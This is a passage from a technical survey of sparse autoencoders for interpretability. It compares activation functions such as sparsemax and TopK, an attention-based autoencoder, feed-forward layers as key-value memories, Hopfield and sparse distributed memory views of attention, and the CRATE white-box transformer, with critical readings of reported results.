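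These differences barely showed in the reconstruction errors. With many active atoms, all four autoencoders reconstructed the points similarly well. TopK had the lowest error because it used two atoms as perpendicular axes for the whole plane, which let it reconstruct every point without identifying any cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues tested how autoencoders handle concepts of different complexity by generating five clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but had similar total variance, and each autoencoder had 512 atoms. TopK used the same number of atoms for all five clusters. Its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. The other three autoencoders used more atoms for the more complex clusters, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all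 clusters and settings. With one choice of settings, the number of atoms SpaDE activated almost equalled each cluster's dimension.

The other two tests used activations from neural networks. The first used a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts and 256 atoms per autoencoder. SpaDE's best features had an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different sparsity for each part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues searched for the best sparsity settings for the other autoencoders but reused SpaDE's settings from the test on artificial clusters, so the tuning did not favour SpaDE. The second test used the image model DINOv2 on photographs from ten classes, with 200 atoms. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores in every class, and a perfect score for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump.

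The results support the claim that the activation function affects which concepts an autoencoder can find, but they are weaker evidence that SpaDE would work better on a large language model. The dictionaries were small, and the F1 comparisons cover only each autoencoder's best few features. More importantly, Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts were mutually exclusive, since each point belonged to one cluster and each word to one part of speech. Assigning inputs to nearby prototypes suits such data well. But under superposition, several concepts are present at once, and an activation may be far from each concept's prototype.

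## A sparse autoencoder built as attention over a learned dictionary

Martins and Astudillo designed sparsemax for attention layers, and Hindupur and colleagues used it in an encoder. The whole autoencoder can also be built as an attention layer, because the two compute almost the same sum.

### The shared formula

Let kᵢ be row i of the encoder matrix W_enc and vᵢ atom i of the dictionary. If bᵢ collects the constants that enter score i, the autoencoder's reconstruction is

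x̂ = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x + bᵢ)vᵢ + b_dec,

where σ is ReLU or another activation function. Attention with a single query q over M keys gives

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q/√d) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q/√d).

With q = x, the two sums have the same form. The factor √d makes no real difference, since it can be folded into the keys. The biases inside σ make no real difference either, since appending a 1 to the query and bᵢ to each key turns the inner product into kᵢ·x + bᵢ. The remaining differences are the final offset b_dec and how scores become weights.

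In the four-atom dictionary, with the atoms as keys and no scaling, the input (2, 1, 0) has the scores 2, 1, 1.2 and 0. ReLU returns them unchanged, and softmax returns about 0.51, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.07. If the score of d₂ rises from 1 to 2, ReLU changes only that coefficient, while softmax also lowers the weight of d₁ to 0.39 and that of d₃ to 0.17.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Transformers already contain a layer of this kind. Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and usually have about 4d neurons. Such a layer computes

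Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ·x + bᵢ)vᵢ + c,

which has the same form as a ReLU autoencoder. The difference is in the training. An autoencoder has to return its own input from a sparse code, while a feed-forward layer outputs whatever helps the later layers predict the next token. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out that one can interpret the feed-forward layer as attention over a key-value memory.

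A feed-forward layer becomes attention over learned keys and values, the same for every input, if softmax replaces its ReLU and its biases are removed. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) moved these key-value pairs into the ordinary attention layers and removed the feed-forward layers. Each token then attends to the preceding text and the learned pairs at the same time. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, their large model used 114 million parameters to match the 0.98 bits per character of an earlier transformer with 209 million. It performed poorly without the learned pairs.

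Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a transformer that kept separate feed-forward layers but replaced ReLU with softmax. It did worse than the merged design, and they concluded that switching to softmax is not enough by itself. However, it also had fewer layers (24 instead of 36), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values of an unmodified feed-forward layer contain. They call the layer an *unnormalised* memory because its coefficients do not sum to one. They randomly chose ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 text passages that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages, and found at least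 one for every key. The patterns in lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the same word. Upper layers had more keys for topics and meanings, such as television programmes or passages that end partway through a time range.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that actually followed the passage that activated the key most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower layers and matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper ones, compared with about 0.0004% for random guessing.

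These keys are much less selective than the features of a typical sparse autoencoder. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, or roughly 400 to 2,000, were active on a typical input. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so many keys may well be polysemantic.

If a feed-forward layer already has keys and values, it is reasonable to ask what a separately trained dictionary adds. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same automatic tests to both. One of them resembles the test by O'Neill and colleagues, in which a language model's description of a feature has to predict where it is active. The scores for the middle layers of two open models were:

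| Source of features | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Feed-forward neurons, ten largest kept | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Feed-forward neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Keeping only the ten largest coefficients makes the neurons nearly as easy to describe as the autoencoder's features, but in Gemma those ten account for just 16% of the variance of the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. A manual check agreed with the automatic scores. One annotator examined 50 features from each source in Gemma and judged that nine of the autoencoder's features, eight of the ordinary neurons and nine from the top-ten version represented a concept. Most features from all three made no sense to the annotator.

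Methods with similar scores can find different features. Ye and colleagues compared Gemma's feed-forward values with the atoms of a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Only 527 of the transcoder's 16,384 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any of the layer's values, and 66% had a similarity below 0.3 with all of them. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split the layer's features into simpler ones or introduced new ones.

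Some language models contain memory layers that are closer still to a TopK autoencoder. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes how these layers compare a query with a large set of learned keys and read only the values whose keys score highest. Scoring a million keys individually takes a lot of computation, so the layers arrange the values in a grid and score its rows and columns separately, which takes only about 2,000 comparisons.

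### An autoencoder made from cross-attention

Wang, Zhang, Su and Huang, at Shenzhen University, started from the other side. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, they built a sparse autoencoder as cross-attention, the form of attention in which the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. The queries are the activations, and the keys and values both come from a learned matrix C with M concept vectors c₁, …, c_M as its columns. For an activation x, the model computes

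1. a query q = W_Qᵀx,
2. a key kᵢ = W_Kᵀcᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_Vᵀcᵢ for each concept,
3. the scores sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d,
4. the weights p = sparsemax(s), and
5. the reconstruction x̂ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ.

W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned d×d matrices. The values are the atoms, and p is the code. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty.

Wang and colleagues expect better results because sparsemax should suit each input's complexity better than a fixed k would, and because deriving keys and values from the same concepts should make the encoder and decoder work together more closely.

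### What the shared concepts change

Substituting the definitions into the score gives

sᵢ = (W_Q W_Kᵀcᵢ/√d)·x.

The vector in brackets doesn't depend on the input, so it is row i of an encoder matrix, and the encoder is linear before sparsemax. After training, one could multiply the matrices together and store the result as an ordinary one-layer encoder followed by sparsemax.

If W_V is invertible, each concept can be written in terms of its atom, and encoder row i becomes Bvᵢ with

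B = W_Q W_Kᵀ(W_Vᵀ)⁻¹/√d.

The same d×d matrix B turns every atom into its encoder row. If B were the identity matrix, this would be the tied encoder of Cunningham and colleagues, which uses the same vector to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. Training can choose a better B, for instance one that gives less weight to directions in which many atoms overlap. But it cannot adjust one atom's encoder row without changing either the atom itself or the other atoms' rows, and there are no biases for individual atoms.

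An ordinary encoder with separate weights could therefore represent everything this one can. Wang and colleagues say that scoring concepts by their similarity to the query allows "more precise weight estimation" than an ordinary encoder. Any such gain has to come from easier training or having fewer parameters to fit.

The attention version has fewer parameters when the dictionary is large. Separate encoder and decoder matrices have 2Md entries, while the attention version has Md + 3d². For M = 49,152 and d = 768, the sizes in the image experiments, this reduces the count from 75.5 million to 39.5 million. For M = 3,072, the smallest dictionary in the text experiments, the count falls only from 4.7 million to 4.1 million, and below M = 3d the attention version has more parameters. Tying the encoder and decoder weights would require only Md parameters, fewer than either.

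A linear encoder also brings back the amortisation gap. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the common near-linear encoders are not expressive enough to learn the usual solutions of sparse coding. The rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues also applies to sparsemax, even though sparsemax's threshold depends on the input. Suppose the encoder must recover the weights α and 1 − α from every mixture αvᵢ + (1 − α)vⱼ. Sparsemax subtracts the same τ from both scores, so the scores must differ by exactly 2α − 1. At α = 1 the input is vᵢ, so atom i must score exactly 1 higher than atom j. If this holds for every pair, the M×M table of every atom's score on every atom is the identity matrix plus a matrix with identical rows. The rank of this table is at least M − 1 but, as in the earlier proof, at most d, so exact recovery is impossible once M exceeds d + 1.

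### Reconstructions as weighted averages

Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, every reconstruction is a weighted average of the values. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the values, and the model cannot exactly reconstruct any point outside it.

As with SpaDE, values of length one cannot reconstruct the input (2, 1, 0). If the values are the four example atoms, the closest point in their convex hull is d₁ itself, with a squared error of 2 and an NMSE of 0.4. The best reconstruction therefore leaves out d₂, even though the input contains it. The sparsemax weights from the previous section, (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), give a slightly larger squared error of 2.05.

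Longer values help with this input but reconstruct weaker ones poorly. Suppose the values are three times as long as the atoms and the score of atom i is dᵢ·x/3. For (2, 1, 0), the weights are then about (0.53, 0.20, 0.27, 0), the reconstruction is (1.92, 0.92, 0.66), and the NMSE falls to 0.09. When the input is halved to (1, 0.5, 0), all four atoms become active, the reconstruction is about (1.56, 1.06, 0.91), and the NMSE is 1.15, so returning zero would have been better. Even the best weights would leave an NMSE of 0.6, because the hull lies too far from the origin.

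Giving half of the total weight to the zero-length atom from the proof by Hindupur and colleagues would produce an exact code for the halved input.

A dictionary with thousands of values pointing in all directions can surround the data, so confining reconstructions to the hull need not cause much error in practice. The sum constraint still matters for interpretation. When an input contains its concepts only weakly, the leftover weight must go to very short values or to values that cancel each other, and those atoms would be active without describing anything in the input. A ReLU code has no leftover weight because its activations don't have to sum to a fixed total. Wang and colleagues do not test whether this happens in their model.

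Because of the constraint, adding the same vector to every value adds that vector to every reconstruction. The values can therefore include the data's mean, which makes up for the architecture's lack of a decoder offset b_dec.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses convex hulls for a different purpose, requiring each *atom* to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the dictionary close to the data and makes it more stable, but the reconstructions may leave the hull. The idea comes from Cutler and Breiman (1994), who required both the atoms and the reconstructions to be weighted averages.

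### Reconstruction error on GPT-2

For text, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using one billion tokens from the OpenWebText collection of web pages. Sparsemax had the lowest NMSE on held-out text at every dictionary size:

| Autoencoder | M = 3,072 | M = 6,144 | M = 12,288 | M = 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
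| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Gated | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.489 |
| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Sparsemax attention | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

It also had the lowest NMSE at every size on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

TopK used 32 atoms per token and BatchTopK an average of 32, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many sparsemax used on text. If it used 100 or 200, its lower error would be unremarkable. The other baselines ran with a single penalty weight of 0.001, so there is no curve of error against sparsity for any method.

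The errors also vary strangely with dictionary size. Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 atoms made the sparsemax error more than seven times as large, doubling it again brought the error back down, and a third doubling raised it almost tenfold. TopK's error rose and fell at the same sizes. A larger dictionary should reconstruct at least about as well as a smaller one, so the runs probably differed in something besides dictionary size. Comparisons within a column may still be fair if all the methods in it shared the same conditions, but the table isn't reliable evidence of how error changes with dictionary size.

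Wang and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured the change in its prediction loss, but they don't say whether a negative number means a higher or lower loss. If it means a higher loss, the ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 atoms raised the loss by 4.7, which multiplies perplexity by about 110, so this baseline was probably poorly tuned. TopK would then have lowered the loss by 0.2 with 3,072 atoms and 0.3 with 12,288, which is hard to believe because its reconstructions only approximate the original activations.

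Sparsemax produced the smallest absolute change in GPT-2's behaviour in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was OpenWebText with 6,144 atoms, where the change was 1.52 for sparsemax, 1.42 for Gated and 1.30 for JumpReLU. Sparsemax had the lowest NMSE of the three there but changed the language model's behaviour the most.

### Classifying images with a few concepts

The experiments on images used CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions that name the possible classes. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 49,152 atoms on a late layer's activations from ImageNet photographs. Training used 2.6 million patches, about 53 per atom, which is very little for dictionaries of this size.

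To see whether a handful of features capture what matters about a class, they found the n concepts that were active most often on that class's training images. They then set all other coefficients to zero, put the reconstruction back into CLIP and let it classify the image. Accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, was:

| Autoencoder | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1 | 22.2 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
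| JumpReLU | 3.5 | 35.0 | 40.9 | 63.0 |
| Gated | 5.6 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 62.5 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 32.6 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| BatchTopK | 1.6 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Sparsemax attention | 10.9 | 42.1 | 59.9 | 65.1 |

Unmodified CLIP scored 67.3%. Sparsemax also had the best average over eleven datasets for every n, with its largest leads when n was small. On photographs of pets, however, ReLU was slightly better with one concept (27.0% against 25.2% for Sparsemax), as was TopK with 50 (79.6% against 77.4%).

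Wang and colleagues do not specify which mask a test image receives. If it is the mask for the image's true class, it reveals part of the answer. This could explain why 50 concepts beat unmodified CLIP on satellite images (47.8% to 38.6%) and textures (50.2% to 44.8%). Wang and colleagues instead attribute these results to the learned concepts, which they say generalise well and filter out noise. Such a leak would raise every method's score, so it need not change the ranking, but the percentages would no longer measure ordinary classification.

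### Which part of the design helps

An ablation on ImageNet measured the effects of the attention architecture and sparsemax separately. With the top ten concepts, the baseline with an ordinary encoder and ReLU had an accuracy of 22.2%. Switching to the attention architecture alone raised accuracy to 24.1%, replacing ReLU with sparsemax alone raised it to 39.7%, and making both changes raised it to 42.1%.

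Most of the improvement therefore comes from sparsemax. The attention architecture adds about two points with either activation function. It adds somewhat more at 50 concepts, where it raises the sparsemax version from 55.3% to 60.0%, and almost nothing when all concepts are available. This fits the algebra above, in which the architecture amounts to an ordinary encoder with constrained weights. The constraints seem to help a little, perhaps because the dictionary is large and the training is short.

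Sparsemax with an ordinary encoder gains 17 points over ReLU, but ReLU had the lowest accuracy of all the baselines at ten concepts. The gain is about four points over Gated, which reached 35.5% without any attention.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their model can help choose k for other autoencoders. Sparsemax activated an average of 24 concepts per input on ImageNet, so they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with 24 active atoms instead of 32 and tested them on Food101, a set of food photographs. BatchTopK improved for every number of concepts, but often only slightly, for example from 49.0% to 49.5% with the top ten concepts. TopK rose from 30.2% to 42.9% with the top ten, but fell from 8.6% to 1.0% with only the top concept and from 55.0% to 47.7% with all concepts.

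The test compared only two values of k on one dataset, so it can't show that 24 is a good choice. Values of 16 or 20 might do even better, since a smaller k forces more of the reconstruction into a few atoms, which raises scores on a test with ten concepts.

### Sparsity and monosemanticity on images

The paper's supplement reports further measurements on images, and Wang and colleagues say that sparsemax performed best on most of them. That overstates its results on sparsity and reconstruction. ReLU had a lower FVU (0.098, against 0.129 for sparsemax) and did better on two measures of how similar the reconstructions are to the originals. Sparsemax had the largest share of coefficients equal to zero and the fewest dead features, but dead features were rare for every method, at 0.3% or less.

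| Autoencoder | FVU | Share of zeros | Mean monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.098 | 92.8% | 0.16 |
| TopK | 0.169 | 96.6% | 0.05 |
| BatchTopK | 0.278 | 81.4% | 0.12 |
| Sparsemax attention | 0.129 | 97.9% | 0.35 |

ReLU reconstructs better than sparsemax but uses more atoms, which is consistent with an ordinary trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Sparsemax has a lower FVU and a higher share of zeros than both TopK and BatchTopK, which is the best evidence in its favour on images.

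The reported shares of zeros do not fit the described set-up. A TopK code with 32 active atoms out of 49,152 is 99.93% zeros, whereas the reported 96.6% would mean almost 1,700 active atoms. The 97.9% reported for sparsemax would mean about 1,000, not the average of 24 on which the retraining experiment was based. A much smaller dictionary of about 1,000 atoms would roughly match the figures for TopK and sparsemax, but BatchTopK would then have nearly 200 active atoms instead of 32. This unresolved mismatch makes the comparison of error at a given sparsity uncertain on images as well.

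The monosemanticity score is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Sparsemax's average score is more than twice that of ReLU, the next best, and a gap that large is harder to dismiss than a point or two of accuracy. Their highest-scoring features are much closer, at 0.96 for sparsemax and 0.92 for ReLU, so sparsemax's advantage is mainly in its typical features.

Wang and colleagues also show failures. In one picture, three active concepts that they label "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl" are nearly duplicates, and the model misses an apple in the same scene. One of the concepts active on an image of a football match also responds to images unrelated to football.

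### Replication and a comparable design

The code is public, but as of December 2026 no independent group seems to have published a replication, and no other sparse autoencoder appears to use attention over a learned dictionary as its encoder. The most useful replication would train sparsemax and BatchTopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with the same average number of active atoms, and compare their errors at several values of that average. This would take fairly little compute.

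An encoder can also adapt the number of active atoms to each input without attention. *SoftSAE* (2026) does this with a differentiable version of TopK, in which the network learns to set k for each input. k rises with the complexity of texts and images, and the trade-off between error and sparsity is competitive with strong baselines. But the differentiable selection is slow and becomes a bottleneck at around 65,000 atoms.

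## Attention layers explained as memory retrieval and as sparse coding

If a sparse autoencoder is nearly an attention layer over learned keys and values, ordinary attention may do something like sparse coding on the tokens of a text. One relevant line of work shows that attention performs the same calculation as certain models of memory. Another derives a transformer-like network from an objective that rewards sparsity.

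### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, is a model of associative memory. It stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged copy of one, should return the original. To do this, it assigns an energy to every possible state and changes its state step by step to lower that energy. The classical version works with binary patterns and has low capacity. With d entries per pattern, it can store about 0.138d random patterns if small errors are acceptable.

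Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for vectors of real numbers. Write the stored patterns as the columns of D, as in a dictionary, and the current state as q. Up to a constant, the energy is

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β)·log Σᵢ exp(β dᵢ·q),

where the positive number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The gradient is q − D softmax(βDᵀq), so a gradient step of size one replaces q with

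D softmax(βDᵀq).

This is attention with q as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. Setting β to 1/√d gives the usual scaling. Multiplying the result by another matrix allows the values to differ from the keys, but only as a linear function of them. A transformer computes its values from the tokens with a separate matrix, so they need not be a linear function of the keys. It also applies the step once per layer instead of repeating it until the state settles.

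The four-atom dictionary shows how this differs from sparse coding. Take the input (2, 1, 0), whose sparse code is (2, 1, 0, 0), and let β = 10. The first update gives d₁ a weight of 0.9996, so the state moves almost exactly to d₁. Further updates leave it there, so the contribution of d₂ is lost. ISTA compares its reconstruction with the input at every step, but a Hopfield network uses the input only as its starting state, so later updates don't restore the parts of the input that the retrieved pattern leaves out.

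That suits a memory, where the rest of the input is presumably noise. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that retrieval usually takes one update and that the error shrinks exponentially as the pattern's *separation* grows. A pattern's separation is its inner product with itself minus its largest inner product with another pattern. It is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for d₁, but only 0.175 for d₄, which overlaps strongly with d₃. If we start exactly at d₄ with β = 10, the first update gives d₄ a weight of 0.85 and d₃ 0.15, and repeated updates move the state to about (0.2, 0.2, 0.91), near the middle of the two. Ramsauer and colleagues call such an average of similar patterns a metastable state. When no pattern is well separated, the state settles near the average of all of them.

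They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with d. With 75 dimensions, β = 1 and an allowed failure probability of 0.1%, their formula guarantees storage of about 11 patterns, roughly as many as the classical network can store. With 768 dimensions, it guarantees about 10²³. But these figures depend on β. At attention's usual value of 1/√768, patterns of the same length no longer meet the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

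Trained transformers seem to rarely retrieve single patterns. According to Ramsauer and colleagues, attention heads in the first layers mostly average over all the tokens, while heads in higher layers average over some of them.

### Sparse retrieval

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the retrieved vector always contains a trace of the other patterns. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) attributes two problems with the softmax network to this: retrieval is only approximate, and the network tends to settle in states that mix several patterns. Replacing softmax with sparsemax removes both problems when the patterns are far enough apart. When retrieval starts from d₄ with β = 10, the two highest scores are 10 and 8.25. Because they differ by more than 1, sparsemax gives d₄ all the weight and returns it exactly, whereas softmax ended up between d₃ and d₄.

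*On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) introduced a Hopfield network whose retrieval step is sparsemax attention. The network performed better than the softmax version on time series prediction, machine translation and problems in which only a few items in a large set matter. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) covers a wider family of sparse functions and proves that networks using them can store exponentially many patterns and retrieve them exactly, whereas the earlier theorem required only approximate retrieval.

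The same paper also describes structured versions that return an association of several patterns. Their output is closer to a sparse code, but they still select patterns differently. Suppose the network can return any pair of the four atoms and picks the pair with the highest total score. For (2, 1, 0) the scores are 2, 1, 1.2 and 0, so it returns d₁ and d₃, the same mistake a one-pass encoder makes.

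### Sparse distributed memory

A second model of memory leads to nearly the same formula, although its design contains no exponentials. Pentti Kanerva developed sparse distributed memory in 1988 as an account of how neurons might store patterns. Patterns and queries are binary vectors with n entries, and each neuron has a fixed address of the same kind. The memory works as follows:

1. To store a pattern, add it to the contents of every neuron whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most h entries.
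2. To read, add up the contents of all neurons whose addresses differ from the query in at most h entries, and set each entry of the output by majority.

A pattern therefore counts once for every neuron that is close to both the pattern and the query. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that this number falls roughly exponentially as the distance between pattern and query grows. For vectors of length one, the paper maps a cosine similarity of c to a distance of (n/2)(1 − c). The count is then approximately proportional to exp(βc), and dividing by the total over all patterns gives softmax attention.

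The approximation needs unit-length queries and keys and a suitable β. Ordinary transformers don't enforce unit length. Their normalisation layers keep vectors at similar scales but don't confine inner products to the range from −1 to 1. The exponential shape also holds only for patterns near the query, since no neuron can be close to both once they differ in more than 2h entries. This has little effect on the output, because such distant patterns would have tiny softmax weights.

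To test whether trained attention falls in the right range, Bricken and Pehlevan calculated good values of the radius h for 64 dimensions and up to 1,024 patterns. A radius of 5 maximises the number of patterns stored, 11 gives the clearest signal for a clean query, and 15 tolerates the most noise in the query. Each radius corresponds to a value of β. They compared these values with the β learned by transformers that normalise queries and keys, trained on five translation tasks. The learned values lay between 10 and 25, among those calculated from the theory. At β = 10, a key with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query gets 0.7% of the weight of a perfect match, and at β = 25 it gets 0.0004%.

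This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The recommended radii assume random patterns, but learned keys are not random, and Bricken and Pehlevan call the radii a weak reference. For GPT-2, they had to infer β from the size of the inner products, and the results were broadly similar.

The word "sparse" in the model's name refers to the memory having far fewer neurons than the 2ⁿ possible addresses, not to sparse codes. Many patterns can contribute to one reading.

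The few tokens that receive most of the attention weight do not always dominate the output. Bricken and Pehlevan found many value vectors in GPT-2 that received very little weight but were so long that they dominated the sum. They therefore recommend normalising the values before interpreting attention weights. Most sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because their atoms have length one.

### Retrieving one pattern and combining several

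Memory retrieval assumes that the query is a noisy version of one stored pattern, while sparse coding assumes that the input is a sum of several atoms. Sparse coding's assumption fits superposition, where an activation combines several concepts. Perfect retrieval would return the strongest concept and delete the others.

Attention can still combine patterns if β is low enough to spread the weight across them, or if a layer has several heads, whose outputs the transformer adds together. In Bricken and Pehlevan's example, the letter A is followed equally often by B and Z. One head can retrieve B and another Z, and their sum represents both possibilities. But the heads of a layer work in parallel, so none of them receives what the others have left unexplained. Explaining away would have to happen over several layers, with later heads using the output of earlier ones, and the Hopfield and sparse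 distributed memory results do not show that this happens.

### An objective for a whole transformer

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. They specified what they think a network's activations should look like, then derived layers that move the activations towards that form. They call the resulting architecture CRATE, short for "coding rate transformer", and describe it as a white box because each operation has a stated purpose.

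Let the columns of Z be the activations of the N tokens in one input. The objective, which they call *sparse rate reduction*, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀.

R is a *coding rate*, an estimate of how much information it takes to store all the tokens to a precision ε if they come from a single Gaussian distribution:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²)ZᵀZ).

The first term, R, is large when the tokens spread out in many directions. The second term, Rᶜ, projects the tokens onto each of K learned p-dimensional subspaces with bases U_k and adds up the coding rates of the projections. Keeping Rᶜ small while R stays large pushes the tokens into a few compact groups that point in different directions. The last term counts the non-zero entries of Z.

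CRATE is therefore designed to make the activations themselves sparse, without converting them into a separate, longer code. Individual neurons would then serve the same role as a sparse autoencoder's features.

The underlying model of the data also differs from sparse coding. Yu and colleagues want each token to come from *one* of the K subspaces. For a single noisy token z with noise variance σ², they show that the best estimate of the clean token is then approximately

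Σ_k w_k U_kU_kᵀz, where w = softmax(‖U₁ᵀz‖²/2σ², …, ‖U_Kᵀz‖²/2σ²).

This looks like attention over subspaces. If each subspace is a single atom from the four-atom dictionary and σ² = 0.1, the formula turns (2, 1, 0) into (2, 0, 0). Unlike a Hopfield update, it keeps the coefficient of 2, but it also drops d₂. The objective is less strict and allows a token to have non-zero projections onto several subspaces.

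### From the objective to attention

Each CRATE layer first takes a step to reduce Rᶜ and then a step that deals with the other two terms. With γ = p/(Nε²), the gradient of Rᶜ is

γ Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZ (I + γG_k)⁻¹, where G_k = (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ).

The entries of G_k are the inner products between all pairs of projected tokens. These are attention scores in which one matrix, U_kᵀ, produces both the queries and the keys. To reach a usable layer, Yu and colleagues make several changes:

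- They replace the inverse with I − γG_k, the first two terms of a series. This is accurate only if γG_k is small.
- They replace G_k with softmax(G_k), so that each token draws mainly on similar tokens. The values also come from U_kᵀ, so the head computes U_kᵀZ softmax(G_k).
- The gradient step would multiply the old activations by a number below one before adding the attention output. The final architecture adds the output to the unshrunk activations, as a standard transformer does.
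- The derivation multiplies the heads' outputs by the bases U_k. The implementation uses a separate learned matrix W. A longer version of the paper, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), explains that this makes training much faster.

The longer version also proves that, for tokens close to one of the subspaces, the negative gradient of Rᶜ points from each token to the nearest subspace. This supports the choice of objective, but the theorem covers the exact gradient, whereas CRATE's layer uses the approximations above.

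### The ISTA step in place of the feed-forward layer

The second half of the layer should make the activations sparse while keeping R large. The gradient of R again contains an expensive inverse. Yu and colleagues avoid it by assuming a dictionary D with exactly d atoms that are nearly perpendicular, in which case R(DZ) is about the same as R(Z). They then look for a sparse, non-negative Z for which DZ reproduces the attention step's output Y. As in ordinary sparse coding, they replace L0 with L1. They take only one ISTA step, starting from Y:

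Z = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ).

If the atoms are exactly perpendicular and η = 1, this simplifies to ReLU(DᵀY − λ), which is the exact solution when the squared error has a factor of one half. Each coefficient can then be computed without correcting for what the other atoms already explain. The original CRATE therefore uses only the easiest form of sparse coding, without the overcomplete dictionary that superposition requires.

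It also uses 3d² parameters per layer, compared with 12d² in a standard layer. Its attention has two d×d matrices instead of four, and its ISTA step has one where a feed-forward layer has the equivalent of eight.

### Accuracy on images

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE to classify ImageNet photographs and compared it with the Vision Transformer, or ViT, the standard transformer for images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
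|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE is 1.6 points behind ViT, which Yu and colleagues reasonably describe as close. But the largest CRATE does slightly worse than a ViT with one thirteenth as many parameters, and more than tripling CRATE's size from Base to Large gained only half a point.

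The gap is wider when training uses no labels. The longer paper trained both architectures with DINO, a method that teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. A linear classifier was 67.4% accurate on CRATE-Base's activations and 75.6% accurate on those of a ViT of almost the same size.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the small dictionary was limiting CRATE's performance. Their version, CRATE-α, changes the ISTA step in three ways. It computes a code A over 4d atoms with two ISTA steps starting from zero, multiplies the code by a second, separately learned dictionary, and adds the result to Y instead of replacing Y with it. A CRATE-Base with large image patches started at 68.5%, and the three changes added 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 points, in that order.

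Trained on more data and with smaller patches, CRATE-α reached 83.2% at the Base size and 85.1% at the Large size. In the closest comparison with a standard transformer, CRATE-α-Large scored 84.6% and ViT-Large scored 85.2% with similar amounts of computation, so most of the original gap has disappeared.

The changes also bring the block much closer to a standard transformer's. If CRATE-α stopped after the first ISTA step, which is a sparse autoencoder's one-pass encoder, it would compute

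Y + D̂ ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ),

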